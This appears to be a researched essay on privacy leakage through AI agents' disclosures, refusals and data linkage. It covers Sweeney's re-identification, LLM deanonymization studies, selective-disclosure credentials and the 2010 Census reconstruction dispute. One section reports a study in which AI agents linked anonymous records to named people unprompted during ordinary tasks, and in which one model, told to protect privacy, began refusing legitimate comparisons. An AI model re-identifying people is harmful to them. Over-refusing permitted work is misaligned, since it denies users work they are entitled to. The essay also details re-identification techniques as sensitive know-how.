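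In their alternative, simulatable auditing, the system decides whether to answer using only the earlier questions and answers and the new question, all of which the asker already knows. In the teacher's case, the agent checks whether any set of monthly figures adding up to $2,700 would make the answer expose a month. Three months of $900 would, so it refuses regardless of what she actually earned. The landlord could have predicted the refusal with the same calculation, and so learns nothing from it.

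The drawback is that the agent refuses a harmless question from nearly everyone to protect the few people whose earnings were the same every month. Later work has tried to make the idea practical for a wider range of questions. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014), for instance, proposes a method for mixed sequences of sums, maximums, minimums and deviations.

### Silence as bad news

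So far the recipient has needed to know something about the agent's rule to learn from a gap. In a market, the recipient can sometimes infer what a gap means from how other people behave. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed what happens when people can prove facts about themselves but don't have to.

Suppose an insurer's customers fall into five equal groups, with expected claims of $200, $400, $600, $800 and $1,000 a year, and competition keeps premiums close to expected claims. If nobody discloses anything, everyone pays the average, $600. Customers in the two cheapest groups can lower their premiums by proving which group they are in, so they do. The average among those who stay silent is now $800, which gives the $600 group a reason to disclose too. That raises the average to $900, and the $800 group follows. Only the $1,000 group is left, so the insurer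 can infer its expected claims from its silence. Economists call this unraveling.

Peppet's *Unraveling Privacy* (2011) applies the argument to personal data. People with clean medical records and high credit scores want to show them to get better terms, and others may then have to disclose theirs too, to avoid the conclusions people draw from silence. Disclosure is still formally voluntary, but it becomes closer to coercion. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes a change in what people fear, from watchers compiling secret files on them to rivals who reveal better records.

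Full unraveling requires that proof take little money or effort and that the recipient know the silent person could have provided it. Everyone must also agree on which facts are good news, and the recipient must be free to act on them. If many customers have no medical records, a customer who shares none may simply have none. If the law forbids insurers to use a certain fact, proving it brings no discount, so nobody has a reason to start.

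Agents make the first two conditions easier to meet. A customer who doesn't send a document may have lost it or not had time to look for it. An insurer that knows the teacher's agent can search all her files in seconds has less reason to believe either explanation.

### When proving a range helps

Sharing information can also benefit customers without leading to full disclosure. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2022) study sellers who use personal data to set individual prices. They find that letting customers control what these sellers learn can leave customers better off than either a single price for everyone or a seller who knows exactly what each person would pay. This depends on the market and on what customers can prove.

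Where sellers compete, customers can benefit even if their only options are to prove the exact fact or say nothing. For example, the teacher might prove to a landlord across town that she would much rather live near her school. That landlord then has a reason to offer her a lower rent, and landlords near the school have a reason to match it. Ali and colleagues find that customers facing a monopolist gain nothing unless they can disclose partial information, for instance by proving a range.

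A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the town has one removal firm with negligible costs, and the most that customers would pay for a move is spread evenly between $0 and $800. If the firm knows nothing about them, its most profitable price is $400, and half of them don't hire it. A customer who proves that she would pay at most $300 gains nothing, because the firm will charge her $300. But if she proves only that her limit is between $200 and $400, the firm's most profitable price for that group is $200, because at any higher price it would lose more from customers who drop out than it would gain from those who stay. She then gets her move for $100 less than the most she would pay.

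Customers with limits between $100 and $200 can likewise get a price of $100, and so on for lower limits. Those who would pay more than $400 have nothing to gain from proving it, so the firm learns from a customer's silence that her limit is high. They are no worse off, since they pay the same $400 as before. The firm also earns more, because it sells to people it would otherwise have priced out.

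Unraveling stops here because a more precise proof would not lower the price. A customer whose limit is $210 already pays $200, and proving the exact figure would raise her price to $210. But in the insurance market, a more precise proof always helps the customers who cost less than others in their group. So whether a range is stable depends on how the recipient would use more precise information.

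The example also assumes the firm is wary of ranges that customers set for themselves. If the customer with the $210 limit could send "$105 to $210" and the firm took this at face value, it would charge her $105. Everyone would then choose a range that ended at their own limit, and the firm would learn to treat the top of the range as the real figure. Ranges work best for both sides if everyone has to use the same set.

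### Deciding before looking

The agent can avoid revealing information through its refusals by deciding whether to refuse before it looks at the answer. It may base that decision on the task, the question, the counterparty and what it has already told that counterparty, because the counterparty knows these too. For example, it might tell every landlord a user's income band but never discuss past evictions, whether the user has had none or three. It should refuse in the same words and after the same delay each time.

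Suppose 5% of tenants have been evicted and always refuse to answer, and a share r of the others also refuse. The chance that a tenant who refuses has been evicted is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95r). If everyone refuses, r is 1 and the chance stays at 5%, so the landlord learns nothing. If half of the tenants with clean records refuse, the chance rises to 9.5%, and if one in ten refuse, it rises to 34%. If only one in a hundred refuse, it is 84%, and refusing tells the landlord almost as much as admitting the eviction would.

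The teacher's agent controls only its own behaviour, and the landlord can't see whether it would also have refused to answer for a tenant with a clean record. Her protection therefore depends on many other agents following the same rule. Letting each user choose what to withhold does not solve this, because people who have been evicted are the most likely to withhold their eviction history. A default that applies to all of a provider's users, or a legal ban on the question, would work better.

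Refusing to answer mostly hurts people whose information would help them. A tenant with a spotless record can't use it to reassure a nervous landlord, who may choose an applicant whose agent answers. In the insurance example, if every agent refused, the customers with the lowest expected claims would pay $600 a year instead of $200. They would have good reason to ask their agents for an exception, and each exception would make the remaining refusals more revealing.

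## Linking coarse attributes to a named person

Even an agent that follows fixed rules for coarsening data and refusing questions has to tell a landlord something. While the teacher's agent is still collecting offers, the landlord doesn't know her name but could try to work it out from what the agent has disclosed. The landlord would have to collect the disclosed attributes, find an outside source that lists the same attributes next to names, match the two, and check that the match is right.

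The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney carried out the best-known attack of this kind in the 1990s. Many US states collected hospital records and passed them on without names, but often with each patient's postcode (ZIP code), birth date and sex. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20, which gave the name, address, postcode, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Two sexes, five postcodes and 100 years of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, more than six for every voter, so most voters shared their combination with no one else. Sweeney matched the two kinds of record to find the medical record of William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts.

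Checking a match is harder than finding it. A voter list leaves out residents who haven't registered, so the one voter who fits a hospital record may not be the patient. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) calculates how confident Sweeney could have been in the match to Weld. In a population of n people, if each of the others has a probability p of sharing his postcode, birth date and sex, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. For Weld, this was 58%. The match had a higher chance of being right, 77%, because even if one other man had the same details, Weld would still be the right choice half the time. Adding the fact that he had five children would have raised it to 99.8%.

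Some statisticians argue that this uncertainty protects people, since nobody can prove that a record is theirs. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) acknowledges that a record can be unique in a sample but not in the population, but adds that an attacker may not need to be confident. A landlord choosing between applicants could act on a guess with a 77% chance of being right. A wrong guess would also hurt the teacher if it attributed a stranger's eviction to her.

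Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that Sweeney's team later put names to 241 of 579 volunteers in a genetics project who had given their postcode, birth date and sex. The project confirmed 97% of those names, if nicknames and variant first names count as matches. The team's own web page, Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?*, gives a range of 84% to 97%. The team found no name for the other 338 volunteers, although their details were just as precise.

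### How many people are unique

Sweeney estimated from 1990 Census data that the combination of postcode, birth date and sex was likely to be unique for 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million people. The figure was 53% with town instead of postcode, and 18% with county.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated Sweeney's calculation with 2000 Census data and found that postcode, gender and full date of birth uniquely identified 63% of the population. The same method gave 61% for 1990, and Golle could not fully explain why Sweeney's figure was 87%. One possible cause is that the 1990 postcode data grouped ages into bands, so any estimate had to assume how ages were distributed within each band.

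Golle started from published counts of men and women of each age in each postcode. These don't include birthdays, so Golle assumed that births were spread evenly over the year. If n people of the same sex and birth year live in a postcode, each has a (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the only one with their birthday. For n = 200 the chance is 58%. If the teacher's town has the national share of 43-year-old women, about 64 live there, and the chance that she is the only one with her date of birth is 84%.

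| Birth date disclosed | Unique with sex and postcode | Unique with sex and county |
|---|---|---|
| Year only | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

When only three attributes are shared, leaving out the day and month of birth cuts the share of people who are unique from 63.3% to 0.2%. Coarsening protects people less as the number of attributes grows. Rocher and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a sample of census records, using how common each value was and how strongly each pair of attributes was associated. They estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique, and the paper's abstract extends this figure to all Americans. A landlord and an insurer can easily ask about 15 attributes between them, though an agent that answers in bands reveals less with each answer than the exact values in this study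 did.

### Why the same answer protects some people less

These percentages are averages, and sharing the same kinds of attributes can expose some people more than others. According to *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, the Pittsburgh area has 70,000 women aged 25 to 29, of whom only 6,500 are Black. If a Black woman of that age shares her race as well as her age band and sex, the group she could belong to shrinks by more than 90%.

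How much an attribute reveals also depends on where a person lives. Sweeney found a Chicago postcode made up mainly of a retirement community, where fewer than 12 residents were under 65. Even that broad age band nearly identifies a person there. Another Illinois postcode had only two Black women. National shares would not show how rare these groups are locally.

Golle's figures show that the number of people who share a sex, postcode and year of birth varies widely. Among people under 50, these details typically fit 200 people. For one person in ten they fit fewer than 40, and the groups shrink quickly at older ages. A 21-year-old man in the postcode of Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California, shares his details with 4,099 other men. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* reports that risk was also uneven in that census, and was highest for people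 who were unique in their block by sex and age and whose race or ethnicity differed from their neighbours'.

An agent can't solve this by giving vaguer answers only about users with rare traits, because a vague answer would then show that the user has one, as "works in education" did. Its fixed bands have to be wide enough to protect the rarest value in them, but it can choose them based on facts the counterparty already has. Once a landlord knows which town the teacher lives in, the teacher's agent can use the bands for small towns without revealing anything new.

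### What happens in a larger crowd

A method that picks the right person out of 1,000 may fail with a million, because more people will resemble the target by chance. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a formula for how quickly accuracy falls as the number of people grows. It measures accuracy as the share of people an attacker would identify correctly. Someone who is unique counts as one, and someone in a group of four with identical details counts as one quarter, because a guess would be right one time in four.

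Fitting the curve takes only two numbers, the average information in the attributes and a measure of how long the tail of rare combinations is. For instance, a method that is right for 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 should be right for about 21% in a group of 10,000. Predictions for a full population based on a tenth of it had a typical error of about 5 percentage points for matches on exact attributes and 10 for machine-learning methods such as face recognition.

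The methods differ greatly in how accurate they remain as the number of candidates grows. By this formula, one face-recognition system could identify 62% of the world's people from a single photograph of each, while the accuracy of identifying authors by their writing style drops quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 candidates.

The formula also shows that the popular rule of thumb, that 33 bits of information identify anyone on Earth, holds for an average only if all combinations of attributes are equally common. With an average of 40 bits, an attacker could correctly identify 99% of the world's population or only 45%, depending on the tail of the distribution. The earlier calculation for the teacher avoids this problem because it uses the number of people who share her particular traits.

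### What language models changed

Sweeney's attack needed two files with columns in common. Most of what people write about themselves is unstructured text, and for years this protected people who posted online under a pseudonym, because a skilled investigator might need hours to identify one of them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) shows that a large language model can now do this work.

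The researchers' main test used 987 people who had linked their account on Hacker News, a technology forum, to their profile on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tried to find each person's account among about 89,000. A language model summarised what each account's posts revealed about its owner. Software turned the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar people had similar lists, and picked the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile. One model chose the most likely match from those 100, or none, and a stronger model checked the choice and scored its confidence. An attacker could ignore matches with low scores.

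When the score cutoff was set so that 99% of the names the system gave were right, it found 45.1% of the people. An older method, adapted from a 2008 attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%. Without the two models that chose and checked candidates, the system found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from reasoning about the shortlisted candidates.

The attack weakens slowly as the crowd grows. An attacker who accepts one wrong name in ten can find 68% of people among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. Extending the trend suggests about 45% among a million. The attack also works better on people who have written more. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' film comments into two accounts and tried to rejoin them. At the same error rate, they matched 3.1% of users whose two accounts had only one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten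 or more in common.

In a separate test, an AI agent with ordinary web search and no list of candidates was given summaries of 338 forum users. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on nearly all the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. These users were probably easier to find than most, because they had linked their forum accounts to professional profiles and so were not trying to hide, and the summaries kept details such as employers. The agent would therefore find a smaller share of careful users. Lermen and colleagues argue that the share of wrong names should change less, since an attacker has no reason to guess more wildly about other people.

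This makes small talk risky for the teacher's agent. The agent may give her age and job only as "in her forties" and "works in education", but mention that she needs a ground-floor flat for an old greyhound, rows on Sundays and is moving because her lease ends in June. It has not generalized any of these details, and a model can search for all of them at once.

### Linkage that nobody asked for

A counterparty may not even intend to identify anyone. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether AI agents identify people during an ordinary task. They gave each agent two tables of ten records, one of them anonymous, with one person in both. In the harmless version of a task, the user might ask whether customers who write reviews also spend more. In another version, the user named a customer and asked the agent to find that person's anonymous record.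 The researchers then repeated the tests with an instruction to protect privacy.

| Agent's model | Linked the person, harmless task | Same, with privacy instruction | Linked the person, named target | Same, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40% | 5% | 72% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 0% | 85% | 2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 77% | 7% | 98% | 3% |

The instruction worked, but the agents completed fewer tasks. On the harmless tasks, success fell from 87% to 77% for GPT-5 and from 97% to 92% for Claude 4.5. With a named target, Claude 4.5's success rate fell from 99% to 45% because it also began to refuse legitimate comparisons, while GPT-5's fell by only five percentage points. The harmless tasks did not require linking the records, since GPT-5 finished most of them without doing so.

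The matching was easy, with only ten records in each table and exactly one overlap, and the test does not show how often this happens at work. Other tests in the paper were harder. On a sample of 1,000 Netflix users, GPT-5 identified 79.2% from two slightly altered film ratings, against 56.0% to 60.2% for the 2008 method, but Claude 4.5 identified only 53.3%. The researchers also gave a web-searching agent 40 search histories that AOL, an internet company, had released without names in 2006. They chose histories with many recurring places and interests, and could confirm the name the agent gave for 10 of them. From 30 masked chatbot conversations, the agent identified one person, out of at most 12 possible users.

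The teacher's agent can't put a privacy instruction into the insurer's system. It also can't tell whether the insurer's software will look her up while checking her application for mistakes. The only part of the process it controls is what it chooses to disclose.

### Can an agent estimate how many people fit?

Knowing k would help the agent make that choice well. *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) describes finding k by matching against a register of the population or estimating it from a sample. Without a register, the agent can still estimate k for basic attributes from published census tables. *Using game theory to thwart multistage privacy intrusions when sharing data* uses such figures to estimate that 157,681 people shared the birth year, state and sex of Craig Venter, a geneticist whose genome is public. Adding his surname to a search on a commercial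 people-finding site left two records.

Census tables often don't cover unusual details, but a language model can estimate how common they are from general knowledge. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) introduces BRANCH, a method for estimating how many people in the world match a piece of writing. The model lists the personal details, works out which depend on which, estimates the share of people for each one separately, and multiplies the shares. In one post, the writer mentions being autistic and having social anxiety. A model that reasoned less carefully used a 10% rate for social anxiety, but the rate among autistic people is about 50%.

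For Reddit posts and chatbot conversations, the researchers compared the estimates with ones that human annotators had worked out from published statistics. The best version of the method came within a factor of five of the annotators' estimates 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the same model reasoning step by step without the method. The models estimated single facts well, with an average error of about 17%, smaller than the typical margin of error in the census figures the researchers used as a check. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing and combining the facts.

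A factor of five is a wide margin for someone in a small town. If ten special-education teachers live there, any estimate from 2 to 50 would count as correct, even though an agent should respond differently to 2 than to 50. Overestimates of k are more dangerous than underestimates because they make a risky message look safe. BRANCH overestimated k by more than a factor of five in 12% of cases, so an agent that divided every estimate by five would still overestimate k in those cases.

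Running the estimate several times gives some warning that it may be inaccurate. With one model, 86% of estimates were within the factor of five when five runs roughly agreed, but only 49% when they did not. So the agent could coarsen the attributes further whenever its estimates disagree.

Even a correct k measures only part of the risk. Zheng and colleagues point out that k = 1 means that someone who already knows those facts about the writer, perhaps a friend, could recognise her, not that any stranger could. The risk can also be higher than k suggests, because the request itself can narrow the group. Ten people in the town may teach special education, but if the landlord also knows that the applicant wants to move in June, only one may fit.

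### Identifiers that travel with the answers

So far the counterparty has had to match on facts about the teacher, but it doesn't need to if her messages carry an identifier that stays the same across deals. If her agent gives the landlord and the clinic the same phone number, anyone who obtains both records can use it to link them, then replace the landlord's age band with her date of birth from the clinic's record.

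An account name, an email address, a payment card and a delivery address can all link coarse attributes to a named person, and an agent often has to provide at least one of them to complete a purchase. These details may leak where the user can't see it. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that passes a home address to an outside tool without including it in its reply to the user.

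The agent can vary some of these by using a new email alias for each counterparty and a parcel locker instead of her home address. Payment details are harder to vary. Phone wallets replace the card number with one tied to the device, but that number is the same in every shop, and card networks attach another reference that links all the numbers issued for one card.

A browser's combination of fonts, time zone, screen size and other settings can identify a person even without an account. Rocher and colleagues' formula predicts that these settings would correctly identify 75% of four billion devices. An agent that browses from its provider's servers may look like thousands of other agents, which helps hide the teacher unless the provider attaches a fixed user number to each request.

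### Proving one fact from a document

A counterparty often wants evidence, which can also be a constant identifier. A payslip given to a landlord as proof of income also shows the teacher's employer, staff number and pension contributions. Credentials with selective disclosure let her prove one fact from a document without showing the rest.

One widely used format is SD-JWT (Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens). The issuer, such as a government office, adds a long random number called a salt to each attribute and computes a hash of the two, a short code that anyone can recompute from the same input but nobody can reverse. It then signs the list of hashes. When the teacher needs to prove which town she lives in, her wallet app sends the landlord the signed list, the town and the town's salt. The landlord recomputes that one hash, finds it in the list and checks the signature. The salts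 keep the other attributes secret. Without them, the landlord could find her birth date by hashing all 36,500 or so dates in a century and checking which hash was in the list.

Mobile driving licences that follow the international standard ISO/IEC 18013-5 work in much the same way. They can also contain entries such as "over 18" and "over 21", so a shop can check that a customer is old enough without learning their birth date. The issuer sets the cut-offs in advance, so the shop cannot choose its own.

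Both formats hide attributes, but by default neither hides that the same credential is being reused. The list of hashes, the issuer's signature and the wallet's public key are identical every time. If the teacher proves to a wine shop that she is over 18 and to a library that she lives in the town, the two can compare signatures and see that they served the same person.

Issuers can avoid this by giving the wallet a batch of single-use copies, each with new salts, a new key and a new signature. The copies must not share an exact time of issue or a number in a list of cancelled credentials, because either would link them again. The issuer can still recognise any signature a shop passes back to it, because it made all the copies.

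This matters for the EU Digital Identity Wallet, which uses both formats and which EU law requires member states to offer by the end of 2026. The law asks for techniques that keep transactions unlinkable when the user doesn't need to be identified. In 2024 a group of cryptographers objected that the planned design could not do this, and recommended anonymous credentials based on zero-knowledge proofs.

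A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be "I hold a licence with a valid government signature, and the birth date in it is more than 18 years ago". The wallet never shows the signature. It makes a new proof each time, with new random numbers, so neither a shop nor the issuer can link two proofs from the same licence by comparing them. Some signature schemes, such as BBS, make these proofs simple, but the security chips in today's phones don't support those schemes. Google has instead developed proofs that work with the ordinary signatures licences already use.

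| What the wallet shows | Can two shops link it? | Can a shop and the issuer link it? |
|---|---|---|
| One SD-JWT or mobile licence, reused | Yes | Yes |
| A fresh copy for each use | No, if the copies share no dates or numbers | Yes |
| A zero-knowledge proof | No | No |

With an untraceable proof of age, one adult could lend a credential to a thousand teenagers unnoticed. Some designs therefore add a pseudonym that stays the same at one shop but differs between shops. This lets a shop notice heavy use without being able to compare its customers with anyone else's.

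The table covers only what the credential itself reveals. If the wallet's owner pays with the same card at both shops, the shops can link her through the card. No form of proof changes how many people fit the fact she proves. Even if the teacher gave a mathematically perfect proof that she teaches special education in a town of 9,000, the landlord could still narrow her identity to ten people.

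## The reconstruction of the 2010 Census and the dispute over what it showed

The landlord needed several facts about the same person to narrow the applicant down to ten people. A census table only counts the people who share one or two traits, so a reader can't see which of the men in one table are the Hispanic residents in another. In a reconstruction, the attacker recovers those connections by looking for a set of individual records that would produce all the published counts. If only one set fits, it must be the set the agency started from.

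### Why too many accurate answers give the data away

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone can rebuild most of a database from enough answers about it, if the answers are accurate enough. *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* (Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer, 2023) outlines this result before disputing how far it applies to censuses. Dinur and Nissim model the database as a column of ones and zeros, which could record whether each of 100 tenants has ever been evicted. The attacker can ask how many people in any chosen group have a 1, and the owner answers each question with an error of at most B.

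Suppose every answer the owner gives is within B of the true count. The attacker asks about every possible group, then finds a list of 100 ones and zeros that fits all the answers to within B. That list is wrong about at most 4B tenants. The tenants it wrongly marks as evicted form one of the groups the attacker asked about. The true count for that group is zero, so the owner's answer was at most B. The list counts everyone in the group as evicted, and its count is within B of the answer, so the group has at most 2B members. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly marks at most 2B tenants as never evicted. If B is 2, the attacker gets at least 92 of the 100 tenants right.

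Nobody could ask about every group, since 100 tenants can form more than 10³⁰ groups. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that a manageable number of questions is enough to reconstruct the data if the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people. To prevent this with a million people, the owner would need errors of around 1,000 in a good share of the answers. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer consider this acceptable because many counts run to hundreds of thousands. It would not be acceptable for a census block, which had 50 residents on average in 2010.

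If a data owner alters the data and then calculates every answer from the altered copy, an attacker can rebuild only the altered copy. The Census Bureau did this for the 2010 Census, when it swapped some households' records and computed its tables from the swapped file.

### From tables to records

The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from that census, nearly 500 for each resident, in 180 sets of tables. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* used only 34 of the sets to try to rebuild a record of every resident's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, which in the census means whether a person is Hispanic.

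Their simplest example is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table shows that this person is white, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. No single table gives all these details, but anyone can quickly combine them.

A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The tables of sex and age list six males and ten females, with an age group for each. Four residents are white, twelve are Black, and none is Hispanic. Another table gives the sex and age of the white residents: a man of 67 to 69, a woman of 55 to 59 and two women of 70 to 74. Everyone else must be Black, and only one list of 16 records fits the tables. An attacker who knows that a 68-year-old man lives at an address on this block therefore learns that the Bureau's file recorded him as white and not Hispanic.

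Larger blocks have to be solved by computer. The 38 age groups, two sexes, 63 racial categories and two ethnicities make 9,576 possible kinds of resident, according to *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023). That paper defends the Bureau's approach, and several of the same researchers helped write it. For each block, the number of residents of each kind is an unknown, and every published count is a sum of some of these unknowns. The equations resemble those for the four beer businesses, but there are thousands more of them.

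The attacker also knows that every unknown is a non-negative whole number, which makes the problem an integer program. So if a published count is zero, every unknown in that sum must also be zero. The Alabama block's count of zero Hispanic residents, for example, rules out half of the 9,576 kinds. The researchers gave the equations to a commercial solver and kept the first solution it found for each area.

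### How an attacker can check the result

The first set of records found to fit the published tables may be one of many. Suppose a block has two residents, a woman in her early thirties and a woman in her early forties, and the race table lists one white and one Asian resident. Two sets of records fit, and each woman's race differs between them. If the Bureau also publishes the ages of white women on the block, only one set fits.

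The researchers measured this uncertainty with what they call solution variability. They searched for two reconstructions that both fit all the tables but differ in as many records as possible. If the largest possible difference is zero, only one reconstruction exists, and it exactly matches the Bureau's swapped file with ages grouped. An attacker can run this test too, because it uses only published data.

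The reconstruction had a single solution for 70% of occupied blocks, home to 97 million people. An earlier run without two of the race tables had a single solution for 65% of blocks, home to 82.9 million people. Adding those two tables let an attacker be certain of the records of another 14.3 million people.

In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) used a tract in Wyoming to argue that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would give the same person a different identity. Jarmin and colleagues reply that he left out tables with single years of age for people under 20 and the full list of racial categories, so his equations were less restrictive than the real ones. The block he singled out also had 450 residents, nine times the average.

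A very large number of reconstructions can fit the published tables and still agree about most people. If a block of 450 residents has ten pairs of neighbours whose races could be swapped without changing the tables, 1,024 reconstructions fit, but they all agree about the other 430 residents. In the 2010 data, any reconstruction that fits the tables can differ from the Bureau's file in no more than 20.1% of records nationally. The uncertainty is concentrated in the larger blocks. In the most uncertain 5% of blocks, which hold 53 million people, up to 42% of a block's records could be wrong.

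Muralidhar's objection is still partly right. About 211 million people lived in blocks where at least two sets of records fit the published tables, so an attacker could not be certain of having the right set. Even where only one set fit, the attacker could be certain only of what was in the swapped file, not of what people wrote on their forms.

That second gap was small. With ages in groups, 91.9% of the reconstructed records agreed with the original responses, compared with 96.4% for the swapped file. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025), a paper on the privacy of the 2010 and 2020 methods, attributes the close match to the low rate of swapping and the large number of counts that swapping had to leave unchanged. With exact ages, only 46.6% of the reconstructed records agreed, because the solver often had to choose an age within a band and could use any that fitted the tables.

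### Attaching names

The reconstructed records have no names, so the researchers linked them by block, sex and age to lists with names. One list combined databases of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates that the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010. Only 37% of its usable records agreed with the census about where a person lived, their sex and their age group.

For the other list, the researchers took each person's identity, block, sex and age from the census responses and left out race and ethnicity. This list represents an attacker with nearly perfect information, such as a company or government office with good records. After linking a reconstructed record to a person, they compared the race and ethnicity in the record with that person's real answers.

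| | Commercial list | High-quality list |
|---|---|---|
| People on the list | 286.7 million | 276.0 million |
| Linked to a reconstructed record | 166.1 million | 267.8 million |
| Linked, and all details correct | 68.5 million | 208.5 million |
| Share of links that were correct | 41.2% | 77.9% |

Most errors in the commercial column come from the list. Even if the attacker had used the original census responses instead of the reconstruction, only 49.4% of the links would have been correct.

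The Bureau had released earlier versions of these totals in court cases. According to *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), a statistics blog post, the high-quality list then gave about 180 million correct links, or 58% of the population, and John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming". Most of the critics set out to challenge these figures.

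Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer argue that the totals count people whom nobody has identified. They describe a block of ten men, all 44, white and not Hispanic. An attacker would attach the right race to all ten names, which would count as ten successes, but couldn't tell which record belongs to which man. If the records also gave each man's relationship to the head of his household, and all ten relationships were different, the attacker would have only a one in ten chance of matching a given man to the right one.

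The objection holds for the totals. A block where everyone is alike adds many successes, although its residents can't be told apart. The attack does more damage where people differ, as Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer also observe, because an unusual combination of age and sex matches only one record. It therefore matters how often the attack exposes people with unusual combinations.

They also point out that in 2010 the Bureau published the exact total and voting-age populations of every block, and argue that the level at which an agency gives exact counts matters more than its choice of method. Jarmin and colleagues partly agree, naming those exact block totals as one reason the solutions vary so little. This weakens any claim that swapping alone was to blame.

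### Was the attack better than guessing?

Population researchers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper compared the experiment to a clinical trial without a control group, because someone who guesses ages and sexes at random will also be right about some residents of a block. They simulated such a guesser and concluded that most of the Bureau's matches could be due to chance. The Bureau was then reporting that 46.48% of reconstructed records matched the confidential ones on every attribute, including exact age, and the simulated guesser did better than that.

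Jarmin and colleagues found that the simulation wrongly let many guesses match the same person. If a block of 100 people includes one 50-year-old woman and the guesser says "50-year-old woman" 100 times, the simulation counts 100 successes, although the guesser has found only one resident. By this method, an attacker who described everyone in the country as a 50-year-old woman would be counted as right 57% of the time, even though such women made up less than 1% of the population. The Bureau's researchers let each confidential record match only once.

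Ruggles, answering a critic of the study, wrote that an investigator would give up after realising that most of the reconstructed data were wrong. This argument is reasonable for exact ages, where 53% of the records disagree with the original responses. It is less persuasive for age groups, since the investigator can identify the blocks that have a single solution and ignore the rest.

It was still right to ask for a control group, and Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, supplied a better one. He guessed that each person had the most common race and ethnicity on their block. This requires only an address, while the Bureau's attacker also had to know age and sex. The version of the Bureau's attack that Francis examined was right 75% of the time for the 85% of people it could link. The simple guess was equally accurate for 98% of people,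 and for 11% it was practically always right, because everyone on their block was recorded with the same race and ethnicity.

Francis got these results from a version of the 2010 tables that the Bureau had protected with the noise-based system it later adopted. He objected to the Bureau's measure of privacy, which treated good guesses about residents as breaches, and did not conclude that the new system had failed. Such guesses are possible because the tables show which groups live where, as the Bureau has always meant them to.

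*A Simulated Reconstruction* tested the same strategy, and the results support Francis on the national totals. Guessing the block's majority gave 76.3 million correct answers with the commercial list, compared with the attack's 68.5 million, and 205.1 million with the high-quality list, compared with the attack's 208.5 million. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the totals alone about whether the Bureau's tables exposed anyone.

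### Leaving one person out

A fair control has to distinguish between learning about someone from statistics on a group and learning about them from their own census answers. In the 2020 Census, 96.7% of the people of Lincoln County, West Virginia, described themselves as white and no other race. Anyone who hears that Jane Doe lives there can be 96.7% sure that she is white. They could be just as sure if she had never returned her form, so the census has not disclosed her answer.

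The leave-one-out test generalizes this comparison. It measures how accurately an attacker could infer a fact about a person from the same statistics computed without that person's record. If the attacker does much better with the record included, the extra accuracy must come from the person's own answers, and the agency has a duty to prevent it.

Running the test exactly would mean removing one resident, redoing the record swapping and the tables, repeating the attack, and then doing the same for everyone else. The researchers instead guessed each person's race and ethnicity from their neighbours. One method always guessed the block's majority, as Francis did, and another guessed each race and ethnicity as often as it occurred on the block. They then looked at the people for whom such guesses fail.

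The 68-year-old man on the Alabama block is one of them. Twelve of his fifteen neighbours are Black, so an attacker who had only their records would probably guess that he is too. Without his record, the tables would also contain no man aged 67 to 69 to link him to. With it, the attacker can learn for certain that the Bureau's file lists him as white.

In blocks with a single solution, 3.36 million people were the only one of their sex and age group on the block and differed from the majority in race or ethnicity. With the high-quality list, the attacker linked 2.42 million of them to a reconstructed record and correctly inferred race and ethnicity for 2.30 million, or 95%. Guessing the majority was right for 2.5% of those linked, and guessing in proportion to the block's makeup was right for 20%. With the commercial list, which covered fewer of these people, the attacker linked 587,000 and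 was right about 560,000, again 95%.

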